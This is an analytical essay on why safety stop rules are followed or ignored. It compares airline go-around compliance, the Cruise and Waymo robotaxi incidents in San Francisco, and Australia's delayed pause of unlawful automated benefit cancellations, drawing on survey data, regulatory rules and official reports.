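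Airlines commonly treat a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute as unstable. At that rate, an aircraft is one minute from the ground at the 1,000-foot gate and 30 seconds from it at the 500-foot gate. The go-around is the default in the manual, but the aircraft will land unless the crew break off the approach.

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in the Foundation's final report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reported that 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews broke off about 3% of these. At the 4% rate, 100,000 approaches would include 4,000 unstable ones, of which about 120 would end in a go-around and about 3,880 would continue to a landing.

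Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, but this figure is uncertain. They get it by multiplying the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by 83%, which their summary gives as the preventable share of runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway). Their background chapter gives a similar percentage for all approach and landing accidents, which would justify the multiplication. If the 83% applies only to excursions, which they say are a third of all accidents, the preventable share of all accidents is about 27%.

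### What the crews reported

The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots online for the project and asked each to recall a recent unstable approach or go-around. About half had experienced both in the previous five years. The researchers assigned these pilots at random to describe either their last go-around or their last unstable landing. The table compares their average answers.

| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled an unstable landing |
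|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Agreed with the company's policy (1–6) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Felt confident about flying a go-around (1–6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Peer or professional pressure to land (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Commercial pressure to land (1–4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Said the company reprimands unstable landings | 50% | 45% |

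Only the differences in perceived risk and in both types of pressure were statistically significant, and the difference in perceived risk was by far the largest. Pilots who had landed gave more weight to their own experience (2.68 out of 4) than to the aircraft's instability (1.57) when they explained their decision. They seem to have judged whether their particular landing would work, which the rule exists to stop them from doing.

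Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots who described a go-around recalled someone prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those who described an unstable landing. Pilots who had landed were more likely to say they should have decided differently.

Random assignment makes the two groups of pilots comparable, but not the events they recalled. The go-arounds more often involved wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway, so those crews had better reasons to stop. The events had also happened about three years earlier on average, and a pilot who landed without trouble may remember the approach as safer than it seemed at the time. The survey therefore shows that perceived risk and go-arounds are correlated, but not how much raising perceived risk would increase go-arounds.

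Many pilots also found the thresholds unrealistic. When asked about a hypothetical flight, they typically wanted the aircraft on its path by about 800 feet, but thought they could correct its speed and descent rate until about 500 feet. The Foundation's own guidance allowed an aircraft circling to land to level its wings as late as 300 feet, so a pilot could reasonably wonder why a small deviation at 900 feet on a straight approach required a go-around.

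### What the managers knew

Presage also surveyed airline managers. Only 164 of the 880 people who visited the survey page completed it, and the analysis used 128 of those responses. On average, managers who gave an estimate put the industry's compliance rate at 20% and their own company's at 34%. Some of the companies may have complied that often, but the researchers could not check, and most managers gave no figure for their own company.

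The monitoring software may have contributed to this. Most airlines require a go-around when any measurement is outside its limits, but many flight-data programs report an approach only when at least two are, so pilots had some reason to think management did not care about the milder cases.

The 3% figure also depends on how "unstable" is defined. *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), describes an algorithm that needs three separate deviations to classify an approach as unstable above 500 feet, but only one below that height. A strict airline policy would count more approaches as unstable, and crews would probably break off an even smaller share of them, because the additional cases would be mild.

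### Proposed changes

Blajev and Curtis wanted airlines to install systems that monitor the approach and announce when it is unstable, which they thought could be the single most effective change. A junior pilot may hesitate to challenge an experienced captain's judgement, and an automatic announcement removes the need to do so. They also wanted airlines to set targets for compliance and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

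Another proposal is to require the monitoring pilot to make a call on every approach. Many cockpit calls are made only if something is wrong, so silence may mean that the approach is stable, that the pilot has missed a problem, or that he is afraid to mention it. If a call is always required, silence is itself a warning. The same change would work for a reviewer watching an automated system, who could report its state at fixed intervals instead of reporting only faults.

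They also proposed relaxing criteria that catch low-risk approaches and allowing some flexibility within written limits. Suppose an airline requires a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew might agree before the descent to allow ten seconds. On a short, contaminated one, they would confirm that seven is final. This lets the crew apply their expertise before they are under pressure and then keep to a fixed limit. The project's review committee wanted an operational trial before the Foundation formally adopted its revised guidelines.

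### The risk of going around

A go-around is a demanding manoeuvre close to the ground, and crews seldom fly one. The pilots surveyed reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The project also reviewed 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports for 2000 to 2012 and classed 18 as high risk and 25 as moderate risk. These 64 cases came from events that had already led to an investigation, so they do not show how dangerous an ordinary go-around is.

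Full compliance could therefore create its own risks. If one in ten go-arounds remained potentially hazardous, increasing go-arounds from the 120 in the earlier example to 4,000 would increase the potentially hazardous ones from 12 to 400. The benefit would have to come from the hard landings and runway excursions that crews avoided by going around.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warns that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely, presumably compared with a stable approach, based on data from 2024 and 2025. The notice does not compare the risk of landing from an unstable approach with the risk of going around from it, which is the comparison a crew already in that position needs.

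The regulator's answer is to make go-arounds safer through practice. Crews often rehearse the manoeuvre from a standard point when they are fully prepared, and the regulator wants them to train from awkward heights, speeds and configurations too. Blajev and Curtis add that airlines should not require a go-around when it is riskier than landing. Both replies are reasonable, but they support designing a better rule more than strictly enforcing the existing one.

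The Civil Aviation Authority also allows exceptions. The captain may continue the landing if a specific, identifiable hazard, such as a fault in an aircraft system, makes the go-around more dangerous. Schedule pressure and unease about the manoeuvre do not qualify, and busy airspace alone normally doesn't either. This resembles the emergency departure from the rules allowed for reactors, except that the captain needs nobody else's approval.

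### Why one rule holds better than the other

Compliance does not seem to have improved much since 2017, though the evidence is thin. The Civil Aviation Authority reports an increase in unstable approaches that crews continued to a landing, but gives no rate. Accident statistics are a poor substitute because they vary widely. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airline trade association IATA, lists unstable approaches as a factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020, while the British notice cites an older Foundation figure of 66%.

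Reactors have no equivalent of the 3% figure, because the specifications set deadlines but do not record how often plants meet them. The evidence that plants generally comply is indirect. Plants ask the regulator for discretion, which they would have little reason to do if they could ignore an expired completion time.

The disruption caused by stopping is unlikely to explain why people follow the reactor rule but ignore the landing rule. A reactor shutdown can lose a plant days of output, whereas a go-around usually takes a few minutes and some fuel. If disruption were the reason, people would ignore the reactor rule instead.

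Enforcement probably matters more. The reactor's deadlines are part of its licence, and missing one is a violation the regulator can pursue. An airline writes its own criteria, and many managers did not know how often crews broke them. But pilots who recalled landing from an unstable approach were about as likely as the others to believe that their company reprimanded crews for it. The threat of punishment therefore does not seem to be enough without reliable detection.

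A set period in which to act may also make a stop rule easier to follow, although neither industry has tested this directly. After a reactor operator declares a pump broken, colleagues have hours or days to check the work and prepare the shutdown. A pilot has perhaps a minute, while also flying the aircraft. The reactor rule also matches the response to the fault. It allows seven days for one broken pump, but if two are broken, operators must begin acting within an hour. The landing rule usually requires the same response whether the aircraft is slightly too fast or descending dangerously.

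The survey gives mixed support to the idea that unrealistic thresholds are to blame. Agreement with company policy was nearly the same in the two randomly assigned groups, but higher among pilots who had only gone around in the past five years (4.78) than among those who had only landed (4.37). Disagreement with the rule may affect which pilots habitually ignore it more than it affects what a given pilot does on a given day. The measured social pressures were statistically significant but small, and colleagues' prompting may have been a response to worse conditions.

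Perhaps the most telling evidence is that a couple of airlines told the project, off the record, that their compliance approached 100%. If that is true, neither the short decision window nor the pressure to land makes the rule unworkable, because their crews presumably face both. Blajev and Curtis do not name the airlines, so outsiders cannot check the figure or find out what those airlines did differently.

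## Robotaxis: when the safe fallback causes harm or the reviewers are overwhelmed

Unlike an airline crew, which can ignore the rule that tells it to go around, a driverless taxi cannot ignore its stop rules, because they are part of the software that drives it. In two incidents in San Francisco, robotaxis caused harm by following their programmed precautions. In October 2023, after a collision, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. In December 2025, cars operated by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, stood at dark traffic lights waiting for remote staff who had more requests than they could answer.

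### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot or should not finish its trip, perhaps because a sensor has failed, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition". *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2026, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car can usually reach this condition without human help, which makes stopping a conservative default.

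The name is misleading. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk need not be the lowest possible, and that the engineering standard that defines the term explicitly excludes safety from its scope. The definition also doesn't specify where the car should stop, so a car standing in a traffic lane meets it, as does one parked at the kerb. Stopping at the kerb is usually better, since a car in the lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance, but the car has to keep driving to get there. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers cars in public service, requires companies to describe how a failing car will move a safe distance out of traffic "to the extent practicable".

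Two kinds of remote staff may help a car in difficulty. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, sets it a new goal or tells it to fall back to a minimal risk condition, but does not drive it. Under the 2026 rules, an assistant must also be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. An assistant who is connected in time can therefore pause a single car.

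### Cruise, 2 October 2023

After the collision, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Neither review was fully independent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into one timeline and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. The findings that reflect badly on the company are therefore fairly credible.

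At about 9:29 p.m., a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of the Cruise car and drove off. The Cruise car was empty, and nobody was continuously monitoring it remotely. The table gives the sequence in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
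|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. Immediate braking would avoid her |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
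| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The software responds to a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

The critical mistake was that the software classified the collision as a side impact when the car had run someone over, and it selected a response for a side impact. Moving to the kerb is usually sensible after another vehicle scrapes a car's side, but if a person is under the car, any movement can injure her further. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors that Exponent identified. The software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her,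 and was wrong about the car's position.

The car's body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors. One side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The car stopped dragging her because her body resisted the wheel, which spun, and the software treated the spin as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A general check on abnormal movement limited the harm after the check designed for collisions had failed. A general limit on positions would have helped Knight Capital in a similar way.

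The car stood still for a twentieth of a second between the collision and the pullover. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected quickly, but the car was already moving again, and Koopman records no attempt by them to stop it. Under the timing condition from the first section, they could not have prevented the dragging, because the decision window closed before they could see anything. Cruise's software made the window that short. If the car had stayed where it was, the staff would have had time to watch the collision video and ask for help.

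Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. He suggests that Cruise may have avoided such a wait because critics had complained about its cars blocking traffic. That August, a long line of stopped Cruise cars had clogged streets in the North Beach district. If he is right, the company replaced a default that blocked traffic with one that could, in rarer cases, injure people.

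He also argues that Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early. A safety driver would probably have noticed that the car had run someone over and could have kept it still. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track the pedestrian through this accident. But to keep the car still, the software only had to register that it had lost track of someone a few feet away just before an impact.

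### Twenty-two days until the fleet stopped

The remote staff saw and heard the collision almost at once, but information about it spread slowly within Cruise. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that anyone working for the company did. Responders arrived eight minutes after the crash and used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep it in place. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team classed it as minor because the remote staff had described it that way. The team raised it to the highest level after two hours, and at 3:45 a.m. the crisis team received a message stating plainly that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

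Cruise had a playbook for such incidents. According to Quinn Emanuel's review, staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive". The meeting that should have looked for the cause focused on media coverage instead.

The rest of the fleet stayed on the road, though hundreds of cars shared the fault that the collision exposed. Cruise's chief executive called the collision an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record, but a fault can be present in every car and still rarely cause a collision.

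The regulator, the DMV, halted Cruise's driverless service in California on 24 October by suspending the company's driverless permits. The DMV says that Cruise did not disclose the dragging when they met on 3 October. Cruise shared the full video with the DMV between 13 and 16 October. Cruise says that it lost the permits partly because it failed to disclose the dragging at the first meeting.

The suspension therefore served as both a safety measure and a response to lost trust, and it is hard to know whether the dragging alone would have led to it. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason for it. The regulator had the authority to stop the fleet but depended on the company for the evidence.

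According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Cruise filed a recall covering 950 vehicles on 7 November. After a collision, the software might pull a car over when it should stay still, for example when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it. A second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, issues permits for paid rides. It opened its own proceedings, which Cruise offered to settle in January 2024.

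### Waymo, 20 December 2025

Waymo's difficulty was closer to the opposite. Its cars did wait for human advice, and too many of them waited at once.

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Mijares Torres (2025), in an article of the same title, reported that social media videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

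Waymo's own *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the most detailed explanation. The company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, a junction where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes it also asks remote staff to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests for confirmation spiked. Staff fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

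Waymo does not say how many requests there were, how long the waits were or how large its remote team was. It blames the outage itself for most of the gridlock, which is plausible because police had to direct traffic by hand at major junctions. These figures don't show how much worse the robotaxis made the gridlock.

As the power cut continued, city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo suspended its service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. This avoided putting them all back into the same traffic at once.

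### How the queue grows

Remote staff can fall behind quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that cars send 40 requests a minute and staff can answer 25. The backlog grows by 15 a minute and reaches 150 after ten minutes. If staff answer in order of arrival, a car that sends its request at that moment waits 150 / 25 = 6 minutes. The average wait over the ten minutes is only 3 minutes because the first cars got an answer immediately, so the average understates the current wait.

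The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, staff reduce the backlog by only 5 a minute and need another half hour to clear it, assuming fatigue doesn't slow them down.

Suppose that on an ordinary day the fleet sends 10 requests a minute for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van in one street and a closed road in another. If those requests arrive independently, more than 25 will arrive in the same minute only about once in 39 days (calculated from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for independent events). The same team would clear the excess almost at once. A manager who studied several months of records could reasonably conclude that the team was large enough.

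Those records would be a poor guide to a power cut, which gives every car in the district the same reason to request help. If each answer takes one person one minute, keeping up with the surge requires 40 people, who would be idle three-quarters of the time on an ordinary day. Few companies would pay for that, so they need to plan for what a car does when nobody answers.

The growth eventually stops, because a waiting car does not reach new junctions. In a fleet of 400 cars, the backlog would level off at 150, when the other 250 were sending only 25 requests a minute. On real streets, however, waiting cars also block each other, as some robotaxis did during the power cut, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them may require staff to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. If staff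 answer requests in order, they could release a car that still can't move because the car in front of it is further back in the queue.

Queue length would make a good trigger. With the invented numbers, a rule to stop accepting new trips once the expected wait exceeds two minutes would take effect after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, when 50 cars were waiting. Cars already on the road would still need somewhere to go, but the company would have 50 stationary cars to deal with instead of 150.

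### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it was updating its whole fleet with information about regional power cuts so that its cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, work more closely with the city and update its training for first responders. It had already trained more than 25,000 of them.

The software change appears to replace many individual confirmations with something close to a standing approval. Once the system has registered a power outage in a district, a car has less need to request confirmation at each junction. This reduces the number of requests sent to reviewers, which extra staff would not do.

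It also removes some human checks when junctions are at their most confusing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the confirmations changed what a car did. If staff almost always agreed with the software, the checks delayed traffic for little benefit, but if they regularly stopped cars from entering junctions at the wrong moment, removing the checks adds risk. Waymo has the records to calculate how often staff changed a car's action, but its account does not include the figure.

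### California's rules of 2026

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of new state rules on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, companies with driverless cars have had to certify that they meet several requirements, including these:

- Remote staff who know the car's situation answer the emergency telephone line within 30 seconds.
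- An emergency official standing near a car can reach such staff within 30 seconds through its voice link.
- Remote staff can immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.
- The company orders its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency message from an official.

The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from the cars, which formed the queue in December 2025. The rules require a company to describe how it assigns the cars' requests and decides how many staff it needs, but the section on remote assistants sets no maximum wait. A company that put both kinds of request in one queue could miss the limit in the next power cut. In the invented example, a fire chief would wait six minutes behind 150 cars, so emergency calls need their own staff or absolute priority.

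The two-minute limit applies to the company's order for its cars to leave an avoidance area, not to the time they take to leave. After stakeholders objected that the draft rule went further than the state law behind it, the California DMV changed the definition of an avoidance area to refer to the company's duty to direct its fleet. The DMV used stricter wording in its announcement, saying that any car already inside the area must exit. A car stuck in gridlock may be unable to exit even if the company sends the order promptly.

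Officials who want to send such messages also need to give notice early, because the company then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. A city that first gives notice on the day of a power cut may be too late to use the system.

The DMV can suspend a company's permit immediately if its cars pose an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete. The DMV can therefore stop a fleet before anyone has found the fault. It can also suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information. For several less urgent grounds, it must give 30 days' notice.

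The DMV can also choose a narrower measure, such as limiting the number of cars, the area or the hours of service, or requiring a person in each car. It had already asked Cruise to reduce its operations in August 2023 after a collision with a fire engine. A company that faces an immediate suspension may request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the suspension stays in force until then. The DMV decides when a public service can restart, and lifts the suspension once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

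The 30-second and two-minute limits are California's own. In the Cruise case, NHTSA received the company's crash reports and recall, and also investigated reports that the company's cars had encroached on pedestrians. California's rules build on these federal crash reports and recalls. Companies must send the DMV the crash reports that NHTSA's standing order requires, and must keep doing so even if NHTSA withdraws the order. The DMV can also immediately suspend vehicles whose driving software is under an open recall.

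### The case against stopping too readily

Both companies had reasons for keeping their cars moving. Waymo's account of the power cut shows that a check which makes one car safer can make a whole district harder to drive through. The cost rule from the first section treats each hold separately, but the harm depends on how many cars are stopped and where. One stationary car at a quiet junction does little harm, while fifty on ambulance routes could lead to deaths. On that view, a car that can safely cross a junction where the traffic lights are out should do so without requesting confirmation.

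Halting the entire service can also cause harm. Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety. If its cars crash less often than human drivers, each day of suspension that moves passengers into ordinary cars will cause some additional crashes. Cruise's chief executive made a similar argument when he cited the company's overall record.

The argument applies better to random accidents than to a newly discovered fault. An overall record averages past trips, and almost none of them tested what the car does with a person underneath it, so the record is a poor measure of the risk from that specific response. A company can also remove that risk without stopping every car. Cruise could in principle have set its cars to stay still after any collision until a remote assistant had looked, and kept the rest of the service running. Some cars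 would then have blocked a lane after a minor bump.

Waymo's argument for acting decisively is stronger, because the cars that stopped did contribute to the congestion. But the two incidents call for different defaults. A car that has just hit something should wait for a person to look, since its software may have misclassified what happened and such collisions are rare enough for staff to handle. When traffic signals go dark, hundreds of cars need the same decision, and the company can make it once for the whole district.

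California will soon have better evidence on the harm robotaxis cause when they stop. Companies must now report how long each immobilised car stood before someone drove it away, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars were blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other.

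## Australia's automated benefit cancellations: a pause that came late

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had months to respond to a problem, whereas remote staff at a robotaxi company have seconds or minutes. On 11 September 2023, government lawyers told DEWR that a computer system might be imposing penalties on unemployed people in breach of the law. The official in charge paused benefit cancellations, the most severe penalty, on 4 July 2024, 297 days later. Between April 2022 and the pause, 964 people had their benefits unlawfully cancelled.

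### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises people on income support who don't do what the government requires in return, which is to agree to a job plan, apply for a minimum number of jobs and attend appointments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two reports by the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, explains how three kinds of organisation share the work. DEWR is responsible for the policy. Outside companies and charities known as providers set most people's tasks and record their failures. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, decides on financial penalties.

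A payment could end in four steps:

1. The provider records a demerit when someone fails to do a task without a valid reason.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check whether the tasks are suitable.
3. After five demerits, Services Australia makes a similar check. If it finds the person capable of the tasks, he or she enters the "Penalty Zone".
4. There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

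A Services Australia officer was meant to decide whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that officers investigated 18,170 reported failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker, most commonly because of illness or confusion about the task. But if the officer recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment automatically.

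### "Must" becomes "may"

Until 2022, the automatic step matched the law, under which the Secretary, DEWR's most senior public servant, "must" impose the penalty if there was no reasonable excuse. On 8 April 2022, an amendment changed "must" to "may", so officers had to decide separately whether the penalty was appropriate. If someone missed a morning appointment without an excuse but came in that afternoon, an officer could decide not to cancel the payment.

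Nobody changed the software or the procedures. The Ombudsman found that the software did not allow for the second decision and that officers did not consider it. A human therefore took part in every cancellation without deciding the question that the law now left open.

DEWR believed that the amendment only described existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia had come close to finding the problem in April 2021, a month before the bill reached Parliament. It asked DEWR what removing "must" would change and described a meeting on its questions as "critically important". DEWR replied that it expected no changes to processes, and the Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia raised further concerns.

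Later checks also missed the error. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that it also tested the software against the law. The cancellations continued for 521 days before anyone questioned them.

### 297 days

The Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service, gave the warning during a meeting about a related matter. DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), a set of internal documents that the department released under freedom-of-information law, includes a chronology of what followed.

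| Date | Event | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2023 | Lawyers raise the doubt | 0 |
| 20 October 2023 | DEWR requests formal advice by 3 November | 39 |
| 25 March 2024 | Lawyers deliver draft advice | 196 |
| 28 May 2024 | By this date, lawyers have told DEWR to treat the draft as provisional | 260 |
| 1 July 2024 | Lawyers give the Secretary their likely view | 294 |
| 4 July 2024 | The Secretary pauses the cancellations | 297 |
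| 23 September 2024 | Lawyers deliver their final advice | 378 |

DEWR spent the first 39 days agreeing on the request with Services Australia, partly because staff were on leave. The lawyers then postponed their delivery date several times and asked how the computer system worked. A senior lawyer's review led to further changes. DEWR often asked about progress. Most of these steps look reasonable on their own, but none required anyone to decide whether cancellations should continue in the meantime. The chronology lists no temporary pause before July 2024, though it covers only dealings with the lawyers and Services Australia.

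The agencies made 985 unlawful cancellation decisions in the 818 days between the amendment and the pause, or about 1.2 a day. If the rate was constant, about 360 of them came after the first warning and about 120 after the draft advice.

### What the Secretary was waiting for

The Secretary had pause authority. The law gives her the power to cancel payments, and Services Australia's officers exercise it on her behalf. The software cancelled a payment as soon as an officer recorded a failure, so the officer could protect someone only by accepting an excuse.

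In her letter to the Ombudsman, which DEWR released, the Secretary wrote that she did not have advice "based on all relevant facts and circumstances" until July 2024. She said the legal work was more complex than she had hoped because of the many decision points, decision-makers and computer systems. She also said the department had treated the question as urgent, and she regretted that the delay had affected more people.

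The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But he concluded that it knew enough to pause once it had the draft advice in March 2024. In his view, DEWR then appeared to pass the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself.

The chronology partly supports the Secretary. The lawyers formally withdrew the March draft on 3 July, and the chronology does not state what the draft had concluded. But the lawyers did not tell DEWR to treat it as provisional until about two months after delivering it. The Secretary eventually acted on what she called "strong preliminary views" 81 days before the final advice, so she did not need certainty to pause.

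She also had a duty to administer the law Parliament had passed, and suspending a law whenever a lawyer expressed doubt would neglect that duty. But this law now provided only that she "may" cancel a payment, so a short pause while lawyers studied the process would hardly have defied Parliament.

When DEWR asked for advice by 3 November 2023, it could have decided to pause cancellations by default if the advice was late. The pause would then have begun 244 days earlier and, at the average cancellation rate, prevented about 290 cancellations. DEWR would have needed to check only whether the advice had arrived, without judging how strong the legal doubt was.

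### Continued payment as the default

A single woman whose only income is a benefit of $836.50 a fortnight, a rate the Ombudsman gives for some single job seekers, is already below the poverty line of about $978 a fortnight for a single adult. (All amounts are in Australian dollars.) If the system cancels her payment, she loses $1,673 over the four weeks.

If DEWR keeps paying her during a legal review and then learns that it should have cancelled the payment, the budget is $1,673 worse off. The government could recover some of this by imposing the penalty later, if the law allows, but it would be taking money from someone who has little.

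If DEWR lets the cancellation proceed and later learns that it was unlawful, it can repay the $1,673, but she will already have missed her rent and borrowed money for food. If the debts, fees and a forced move cost her another $2,000 (an illustrative figure), the wrongful cancellation has cost her $3,673. Under the cost rule, continuing the payment is cheaper if the cancellation has more than about a 31% chance of being wrongful. That threshold falls to about 19% if the government could recover half of a mistaken payment.

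This calculation probably sets the threshold too high. The $1,673 is a transfer, so either the woman or the budget is better off by that amount, whereas her debts and her move are losses that nobody gains from. The main drawback of continuing payments is that they weaken the incentive to look for work and keep appointments.

That drawback would probably have been small here, because a pause on cancellations left the other penalties in place, and job seekers would still have had good reason to keep their appointments. According to the Ombudsman, providers issued 1,373,295 temporary suspensions to 734,220 people in 2023–24, and only 6,895 of those people also faced a financial penalty.

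An unnecessary pause would also have had a modest total cost. Compensation has averaged about $1,445 a person, so continuing to pay everyone affected by the estimated 360 cancellations after the warning would have cost about $520,000, even if every cancellation had been lawful. DEWR later paid the consultancy Deloitte $439,142 to review the system.

Many of the people affected could not easily absorb the loss. According to DEWR's records, 24% had at least one recognised vulnerability, such as homelessness or mental illness. First Nations people made up 46% of those who lost payments, compared with an average of 16% of people using the provider service.

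The framework already continued payments by default for people outside the Penalty Zone. After a failure, they had five business days to give a valid reason or get back in touch with their provider before a suspension took effect. In the Penalty Zone, the suspension took effect immediately, so someone who had been in hospital lost access to the money before they could explain. The Ombudsman considered this unfair and recommended giving everyone the five days.

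Services Australia did not accept the recommendation, saying the policy was DEWR's to decide. DEWR accepted the report's recommendations "as they pertain to the department" in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), published on 9 December.

### What the pause left running

The July 2024 pause covered only one kind of decision. DEWR added three more over the next eight months:

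| In force from | Decisions that DEWR paused |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancellations for repeated failures |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancellations for not getting back in touch within four weeks of a notice |
| 5 March 2025 | Cancellations and waiting periods for people held responsible for losing a job |
| 6 March 2025 | One-week and two-week reductions for repeated failures |

Reductions continued for 245 days after the first pause. This delay is hard to understand, because the 2022 amendment gave officers the same discretion over reductions as over cancellations.

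The September pause also failed to stop everything it covered. Between October and December 2024, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments. When a decision-maker orders a pause, somebody has to check that the software has stopped, especially if the pause depends on continuing manual work. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it was maintaining the first pause manually.

The cancellations covered by the September pause may have affected far more people than the first group. The Ombudsman noted concerns about them and cited a *Guardian* report that the government had illegally cancelled the payments of more than 300,000 Australians. He did not investigate that figure.

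Suspensions continued throughout. The Australian Council of Social Service, which campaigns for people on low incomes, counted a million in the year before December 2025 (ACOSS, 2025). DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* describes how the reviewers examined the software and interviewed staff. Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. But a briefing to the minister, which DEWR also released, said the review did not justify suspending the whole framework, because the system produced relatively few errors while handling more than 640,000 cases a month.

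A low count of software faults is weak reassurance here. The 985 cancellations followed the business rules that DEWR used to test its software, so the count might not have included any of them.

DEWR did not announce the first pause publicly and took 146 days to tell the Ombudsman's office. Job seekers kept receiving warnings based on the old rules. In one letter dated 7 February 2025, Services Australia warned that the recipient's payment could be cancelled after the next failure, though such cancellations had stopped seven months earlier.

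### Compensation and conditions for restarting

DEWR first contacted the affected people about compensation on 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion properly. It recommended compensation for 603 people based on its own records and asked the other 361 for more information. Of the 54 who replied, 37 qualified. A second search of the records added 11 more. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 had received a total of $872,964.

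The Ombudsman found this unfair because people had to find evidence, in some cases more than three years old, to correct the agencies' mistake. DEWR's first letter did not include the cancellation date. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. Nobody had done so by 1 December 2025, possibly because few people had such losses or because the process discouraged claims.

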